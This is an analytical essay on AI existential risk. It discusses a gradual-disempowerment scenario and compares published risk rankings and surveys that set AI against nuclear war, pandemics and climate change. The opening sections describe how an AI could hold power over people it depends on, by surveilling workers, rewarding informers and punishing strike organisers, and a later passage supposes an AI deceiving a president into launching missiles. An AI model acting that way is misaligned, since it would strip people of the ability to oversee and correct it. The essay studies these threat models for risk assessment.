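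The AI in this society would be digital-only, receiving pictures and sending speech while people did all the lifting, digging and repairing. It would depend completely on human labour for its electricity and chips. Yet it would control nearly everything that happened, so neither its lack of a body nor its dependence on that labour would be enough to keep people in charge.

Taking instructions from software is not in itself a catastrophe. Many warehouse workers wear headsets that tell them which shelf to go to next, but they can resign, and their managers can replace the software. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions may keep the right to overrule those decisions, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The earpiece society would be an existential catastrophe only if people everywhere had lost all realistic means of ending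 it. An AI running one country this way would not qualify while other countries could still intervene.

Lee says he hopes people wouldn't put up with such a life. The workers would have enormous power if they acted together, because the AI would stop running soon after they stopped working. But a single worker would have very little, since the AI would supply the skill and could quickly train a replacement.

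The AI also wouldn't need everyone's cooperation. Lee thinks such a society would take tens of millions of workers. If it took 40 million and 99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people refused, the remaining 1 per cent would still provide 80 million, twice as many as needed. But those people would have to be in the right places. Those who refused would also have to leave the power stations alone, which is hard to imagine unless the AI had soldiers or police on its side.

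People would have to plan a strike while wearing the AI's cameras, or in whatever time they had without them. If the AI controlled pay and food, it could reward informers and punish organisers. Human rulers have used the same methods to stay in power for decades, even though they would have fallen if enough people had disobeyed at once, as people did in Eastern Europe in 1989. Mass refusal is therefore possible, but it depends on each person believing that many others will refuse too.

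The AI's position would strengthen over time if robots kept improving. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people have leverage partly because the system depends on their work, but that later it won't. A strike could stop the AI while it relied on 40 million essential workers, but might only speed up their replacement once just a few thousand were left.

### Ownership, votes and force

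Even if people did no useful work, they might still own the machines that did. AI companies would have shareholders, who could use AI advisers to invest as skilfully as anyone else. If the AIs faithfully served their owners, the most likely danger would be a small group of very rich people ruling everyone else. That could be terrible, but some humans would still be in control.

Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the researcher Beren Millidge. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning a lot at the start of rapid growth doesn't guarantee power at the end. But the landowners lost to other people, so the example doesn't show that all human owners could lose to machines.

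David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has a stronger argument about ownership. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he imagined a small remnant of "legacy humans" who own, on paper, a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but don't produce or decide anything. He compared them to kings who supposedly owned everything but became figureheads. He wasn't certain that their property rights would fail, and noted that keeping humans alive might be very cheap. But owners who couldn't understand or direct their property would depend on courts and police to protect it, and AI might be running those too.

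*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes company-like bodies called A-corps for AI agents, relies on politics instead. It accepts that A-corps might come to control much of the economy, but argues that people could still elect representatives, regulate AI, and tax AIs to give money to workers who had lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues respond that elections could continue but have little effect if politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law said. Politicians who take advice still keep their power, though, as long as they can get a second opinion and reject the first. The danger is greatest if every available adviser is a copy of the same system.

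A vote also matters only if somebody enforces the result. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that loses their loyalty can fall. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow that kind of disobedience. It suggests countries might insist that their enemies keep humans in charge of weapons, because a fully autonomous force without compassion would be more dangerous to face. However, countries could not easily check whether their enemies were doing so.

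### Whether the loss would be permanent

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both gradual accounts for treating people as onlookers. He says they include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, above all organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects stronger resistance to AI, because many of those it displaces will be skilled professionals who know how to organise.

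The criticism is only partly fair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests and riots, though they add to the chaos, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance could stop a revolt before it grew. Jedlička also accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 was more successful, winning limits on studios' use of AI. But the writers won because the studios still needed scripts from them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage.

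Jedlička has a better case against the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and traditions, so he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and with different results. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that limited AI would fall behind, so the strongest economies would be those where people had the least control. Competition has not had such a uniform effect in the past, since democracies and dictatorships have existed side by side for generations. A single country where people kept control could show others that it was possible, and might help them regain it. Jedlička still thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict.

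To be permanent, a loss of control would have to survive every later attempt to undo it. If people had a constant 1 per cent chance each year of regaining control, the chance that they were still without it after 500 years would be

0.99 to the power of 500 = about 0.7 per cent.

But if that 1 per cent chance halved every ten years, as machines took over more work and people forgot how to do it, people would have only about a 14 per cent chance of ever regaining control. Both sets of figures are invented, but they show that the dispute depends more on whether recovery becomes harder over time than on how hard it is at the start.

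Many political changes have been reversed. The English abolished their monarchy in 1649 and restored it in 1660, and the Soviet Union fell after about 70 years. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have often changed radically, but argue that past rulers always relied on people, so a system that stopped meeting basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI removed that reliance, past reversals would be a poor guide. This is a good reason not to assume that people would recover control, but it isn't evidence that they couldn't. As long as AI needs tens of millions of workers, a system that stops meeting basic human needs should still eventually collapse.

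### Whether it belongs beside extinction

Some people deny that losing control would necessarily be a catastrophe. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Kulveit (2025) posted a link to *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett commented that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He noted that aristocrats lost influence because of the industrial revolution and that few people now regret it. The comparison works only if those who gain power have interests that matter morally, as nineteenth-century workers and merchants did, and nobody knows whether AI systems would. The aristocrats' descendants also became citizens with equal rights, whereas disempowered humans might have no say at all.

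*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a less radical reason for doubt, arguing that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. An airline passenger, for example, can't fly the plane but still chooses where to go. The paper also describes Bales's distinction between three kinds of disempowerment, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. The third could happen without the other two, leaving people free and comfortable in their own lives.

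Many people would consider that a much smaller loss than extinction, and some might not consider it a loss. Kulveit and colleagues disagree, because even a prosperous humanity would have lost the chance to direct the world's resources towards its own goals. They also think disempowerment could lead to extinction if people could no longer secure the land and energy they need to live. That claim needs a separate argument, since an economy thousands of times larger than today's could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of its output. Whether it did would depend on what the AIs running it valued, or on whether people had secured a lasting claim to that fraction while they still had the power to.

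## How AI is ranked against the other dangers, and how far the rankings can be trusted

Dangers can be ranked by how many people they would kill or by how much of humanity's future they put at stake. A peaceful loss of human control to AI wouldn't appear in the first ranking but could come near the top of the second. People who argue over whether AI is a bigger danger than nuclear war or climate change are often using different rankings.

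### What "bigger" can mean

Suppose one danger has a 30 per cent chance of killing 1 billion people, and another has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the death toll:

0.30 × 1 billion = 300 million

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

By this measure, the first danger is nearly four times as big. But 7 billion people would survive it, so anyone who cares most about extinction would rank the second danger higher.

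Counting future generations can also reverse a ranking by expected deaths. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the American government, mentions that on some assumptions 80 trillion more people could live in the future. If their lives counted as much as those of people alive today, a 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 800 billion lives. Whether to count people who may never be born is an ethical question that can't be settled with evidence about weapons or software.

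Other people give priority to harm that is already happening. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and heart disease more than 20 million, according to Willis and colleagues. By this measure, climate change ranks above AI and nuclear war because it is killing people now through heat and storms. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and few deaths have any plausible link to AI.

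A danger can also deserve more attention because it is easier to prevent. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to stop a supervolcano from erupting, but leaders can prevent a nuclear war by choosing not to start one. A government might sensibly spend more on a smaller danger if the money would achieve more there.

### Toby Ord's estimates

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The respondents put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports. They ranked AI and molecular nanotechnology weapons as the most likely causes, at 5 per cent each. Nobody has built such weapons since, and recent rankings seldom include them.

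The best-known ranking comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, within the next 100 years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
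| All causes, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord said his figures were meant to show the right order of magnitude, so each could be several times too high or too low. An error of that size could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, whose estimates differ only by a factor of three. It would take a much bigger error to put nuclear war above AI, because those estimates differ by a factor of 100. But this assumes Ord got the orders of magnitude right. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in them, and Thorstad considers the figures for pandemics and climate change far too high.

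In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said the outlook had improved for climate change, because very high emissions now seemed less likely, but had worsened for nuclear war after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For AI, he described both improvements, such as much more attention from governments, and setbacks, such as fiercer competition between companies.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

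Ord's ranking is one person's judgement. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out whether people who disagreed about such dangers would move closer to agreement by arguing about them. It included 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. The participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

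The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median specialist gave 20 and 6 per cent. The table shows the median estimates for each danger by 2100.

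| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. These estimates are consistent because a nuclear war could easily kill 800 million people and still leave survivors all over the world, whereas an AI might pursue the survivors. The comparison also depended on the date. They gave nuclear war a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, 50 times the 0.01 per cent they gave AI.

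AI comes first on both outcomes in the specialists' columns, but AI specialists supplied the figures for AI, and nuclear specialists those for nuclear war. People who choose to study a danger probably take it more seriously than most, so the ranking partly reflects how worried each profession is. The specialists' figures for the three causes of catastrophe also add up to 23 per cent, more than the 20 per cent they gave for all causes. The totals needn't match, because the figures are medians from different people and a pandemic that AI helped to start could be counted twice.

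*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that participants still disagreed widely after arguing, with "minimal convergence", and that AI divided them most. The institute then had 22 people who disagreed about AI work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 160 even though each group had heard the other's best arguments.

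These forecasts are dated, because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The median superforecaster expected an AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

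The mistake matters because the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when they assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their low estimates therefore depended partly on expecting slow progress, and that expectation now looks much weaker. They could still be right that AI won't kill everyone, even if they were wrong about how fast it would improve.

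### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey in May and June 2026, which covered catastrophes from any cause and those directly caused by AI. The survey kept the earlier threshold for a catastrophe, 10 per cent of humanity dying within five years.

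The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 5 per cent, and of a catastrophe from any cause at 10 per cent. The estimate for AI depended heavily on how fast the technology improved. If AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median estimate was 2 per cent. If by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median estimates were 10 per cent for AI and 15 per cent for any cause.

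The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each expert. The median share was about 67 per cent in the fast scenario, more than all the other dangers combined, and 30 per cent in the slow one. AI could still be the largest single danger at 30 per cent, depending on how the rest is split among nuclear war, pandemics and other causes, but the institute didn't publish that breakdown.

These experts gave AI a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, lower than the 12 per cent the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022, even though AI had improved faster than expected. The two groups were different people, so the lower figure doesn't mean that anyone became less worried.

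The Forecasting Research Institute has also used AI models to forecast catastrophes. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecasts of four leading models on 10 September were a 12.3 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 19 per cent chance of one from any cause, so AI accounted for about two-thirds of the forecast risk. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5 per cent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra).

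In July an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. That is a reason to take AI forecasts seriously on questions that resolve soon, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. The models also learned from text that includes people's published estimates of these dangers, so their forecasts aren't an independent check on the human ones.

### Assessments that don't rank the dangers

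In 2022, Congress required an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues carried it out, covering AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. They didn't rank the six by probability because the evidence about them was so uneven.

They could say that the largest volcanic eruptions happen about once every 15,000 years and that the chance of more than 4°C of warming is less than 1 per cent. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 per cent. They called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little evidence or rigorous modelling to draw on. The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents have since provided more evidence about what AI systems can do, but not about how often such systems would cause a catastrophe.

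Willis and colleagues treat AI partly as a risk multiplier. The first consequence they list for it is that it amplifies nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This makes it hard to rank AI separately from those dangers.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, combines several dangers in one symbol, the Doomsday Clock. In January 2026 it moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and discussed nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI in its statement. The move reflects the judgement of the Bulletin's experts that the overall danger has grown. The clock doesn't give a probability or show how much AI contributed to the setting.

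### Estimates for AI alone

The most quoted numbers come from surveys that cover only AI, so they can't be used to rank it against other dangers. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers, without setting a date, how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. It published the results in September 2026. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median 10 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid").

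In AI Impacts' previous survey, in 2023, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. The median has since doubled while the mean has barely moved, probably because people tend to answer in round numbers. If many researchers choose either 5 or 10 per cent, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers, with about a quarter putting the chance at 25 per cent or more.

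Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from less than 0.01 per cent (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance within a decade above 10 per cent.

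In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate and describes p(doom) as a made-up number that saves people from keeping a complicated question in their heads. Hinton has likewise called his own estimates a gut feeling.

Dario Amodei's estimate shows how easily a number's meaning can be lost as people repeat it. Axios reports a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within a few decades, which is a far more specific and alarming claim.

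### LeCun's comparison with nuclear war

LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the founder of AMI Labs, says any p(doom) is a wild guess, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", Axios reports. It is reasonable to compare risks without precise numbers, just as a person can believe that lightning kills fewer people than cars do without knowing either total.

The claim compares two different outcomes, though. A nuclear holocaust could kill billions of people and leave a billion alive, while "doom" often means extinction, so LeCun could be right even if AI were the greater extinction danger. The tournament's superforecasters held a milder version of both views, ranking nuclear war first for catastrophe and AI first for extinction.

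If LeCun means that AI is also less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, he disagrees with both groups in the tournament. His estimate of less than 0.01 per cent for AI is below even the 0.07 per cent that superforecasters gave for extinction by nuclear war. His view depends on his belief that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Thousands of nuclear weapons already exist, and leaders could launch them today, whereas AI capable of causing extinction doesn't exist yet. This argument is strong for the next few years but weaker for the rest of the century.

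### Public opinion

In spring 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of five threats was most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42 per cent, followed by climate change, and AI came last with 4 per cent. But people can seem far more afraid of AI when a poll asks only about AI. In October 2025, 53 per cent of the 1,770 American adults YouGov polled for Yahoo News said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

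Both results could be accurate. AI became more prominent between the polls, and a person can think AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity and still think nuclear war is more likely to.

The YouGov poll is harder to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Members of the public in that survey put the chance of AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 at only 35 per cent. Destroying humanity would far exceed that threshold, so it should seem less likely, unless people expect it after 2050. The two samples were different, but the answers also suggest that people who tick "somewhat likely" aren't estimating a probability and may just be saying that they are worried.

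### The missing base rate

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from its base rate, the frequency of past fires in similar houses. Geologists can do something similar for the largest eruptions. With a chance of 0.000067 in any year, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.000067) to the power of 100 = about 0.7 per cent.

There is no such record for AI, because no AI has ever killed a large part of humanity. A simple rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little the absence of disaster tells us. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance of it happening next year at

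1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

If we count the roughly 70 years since researchers founded the field of AI, the rule gives 1 in 72, or about 1.4 per cent. If we count only the four years since ChatGPT, on the grounds that earlier programs were too weak to matter, it gives 1 in 6. We can't trust either figure, because the result depends almost entirely on which years we count.

ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three obstacles to estimating extinction risks. Some events are extremely rare, some developments have no precedent, and some scenarios involve several dangers that interact. The last two obstacles apply to AI. There has been no large-scale nuclear war either, but researchers know how many weapons exist and what an explosion does, and they can study past false alarms. Forecasters of nuclear war therefore have to guess less, though they still disagree widely.

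The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments can't rely on estimates of this risk. They first published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They point out that people trust a number more than a vague warning because most probabilities come from a tested method, but these estimates don't. If two people announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before discussing the percentage.

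They also make a political argument. A government that restricts people's freedom should be able to explain why, and it can't do that if its reason is a number that even the forecaster can't explain. Expensive restrictions on AI need a better justification than an average of guesses, but a government can give one without a probability, for example by showing that a model can break into well-defended networks.

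### Who chooses to answer

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them, Portfolio reports. If the people who replied were more worried than those who didn't, the average would be too high. For example, if the silent 90 per cent would have given an average of 5 per cent, the average for everyone would be

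0.1 × 18.3 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.3 per cent.

The 5 per cent is invented, and those who didn't reply could equally well be more worried than those who did. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to prevent such a difference by paying respondents, sending reminders and not revealing the survey's topic in the invitation, so that people's views on AI risk wouldn't affect whether they took part.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). A neutral invitation can't prevent people from dropping out, as he did, once they see the questions. But researchers at the leading AI companies, who have given several of the most serious warnings, are probably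 under-represented because those companies now publish less.

The wording may also affect the answers, since asking about extinction brings it to mind. Portfolio reports that in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is compatible with AI Impacts' result, because someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction in the long run may worry more about false information this year.

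Audiences who choose to attend an event about the danger give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average estimate of 50.5 per cent among the audience before a public event at Harvard University. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A newspaper could honestly attribute almost any view to "experts" or "members of the public", depending on which group it asked.

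### Different outcomes under one name

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46 per cent beside people who were estimating other things, so he seems more than twice as pessimistic about mass death as he was.

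Surveys that set a lower threshold for catastrophe produce much higher probabilities. In late 2025 MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of these more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the study defined a catastrophe as anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The NotPetya cyberattack did about a tenth of that financial damage without threatening human survival. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at only 0.3 per cent.

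The ranking can also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. The tournament's threshold is the death of 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Nuclear war could kill that many people within days. The threshold almost rules out climate change, which could kill far more people than any past war without meeting it if the deaths were spread over a century. Willis and colleagues cite another definition, which counts anything that kills more than 10 million people or does more than $10 trillion of damage as a global catastrophe. COVID-19 meets that definition but falls far short of the tournament's.

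AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which includes a peaceful loss of control. Surveys about nuclear war and pandemics usually count only deaths, so comparing the researchers' 18.3 per cent for AI with the tournament's 0.55 per cent for extinction by nuclear war would exaggerate the gap between the two dangers.

### Counting a pandemic that AI helped to cause

If someone used AI to design a germ and started a pandemic, the deaths could count as a biological disaster or an AI disaster. To see how much this matters, suppose there are five ways in which a catastrophe could happen this century, that no two of them happen together, and that their probabilities are as follows:

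- A pandemic that has nothing to do with AI: 2 per cent.
- A pandemic from a germ that AI helped someone to design: 3 per cent.
- A nuclear war that has nothing to do with AI: 2 per cent.
- A nuclear war that starts with an AI's false warning: 1 per cent.
- An AI that kills people by some other means: 1 per cent.

The total chance of a catastrophe is 9 per cent. The ranking depends on whether we count a pandemic or war as an AI catastrophe when AI contributes to it.

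| How to count the mixed cases | Pandemics | Nuclear war | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what kills people | 5% | 3% | 1% | 9% |
| As AI disasters | 2% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| In both columns | 5% | 3% | 5% | 13% |

AI ranks last by the first method and first by the second, although the facts are the same. The third method counts 4 percentage points twice, so its sum is too high.

We could also ask how much the danger would fall if AI didn't exist. If a third of the attackers who used AI to design a germ would have succeeded without it, AI would be responsible for 2 of those 3 percentage points. This figure is the most useful for deciding what to do about AI, but also the hardest to estimate, because it requires forecasting a world without AI. It should also subtract the disasters that AI prevents, for instance by helping scientists develop vaccines faster.

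In the real surveys, forecasters have to decide some of this for themselves. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", while the AI models were asked about catastrophes with AI as the "proximate cause", or immediate cause. If an AI deceived a president into launching missiles, careful forecasters could disagree about whether that counted.

The panel's written explanations suggest that this affected the results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts who gave AI a large share of the total said it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share treated nuclear war and pandemics as separate dangers. So the finding that AI accounts for two-thirds of the danger if it advances quickly depends partly on what the experts expect to happen and partly on which catastrophes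 they attribute to AI.

### Why forecasters use numbers anyway

People who describe a risk in the same words may disagree about how likely it is, and asking them for numbers can reveal this. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the report, meant a chance of about 65 per cent. His colleagues had all approved the same sentence, but when he asked what they had meant by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

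The same could happen with AI. Two people might both call extinction "unlikely" when one puts the chance at 5 per cent and the other at 0.01 per cent, a 500-fold difference. If they gave numbers, they would at least know that they disagree.

Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that forecasts made now will let researchers track how beliefs about the risks change and what people expect different policies to achieve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defends the estimates more cautiously, accepting that nobody can know the objective probability but saying that the judgements of knowledgeable people should still help to set priorities. Governments have to divide money among these dangers whether or not anyone estimates the probabilities, and a government that spends nothing on one danger is acting as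 if it were small.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with part of this. They think forecasting is generally worthwhile, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They object to probabilities of existential catastrophe, which nobody can score. Researchers can score forecasts about the next few years, and by doing so they learned that AI had improved faster than the tournament's participants expected. But accuracy on such questions may not carry over to extinction, since someone good at predicting next year's test results could still be poor at judging what a superintelligence would do.

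Comparisons between one person's estimates are probably more trustworthy than the estimates themselves. Someone who is too gloomy about one scenario is likely to be too gloomy about the others, so dividing one estimate by another cancels some of the error. The panel's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at about 10 per cent if AI advanced quickly and 2 per cent if it advanced slowly. The fivefold ratio could be roughly right even if both figures were far too high or far too low. Companies and governments can also influence how fast AI advances.
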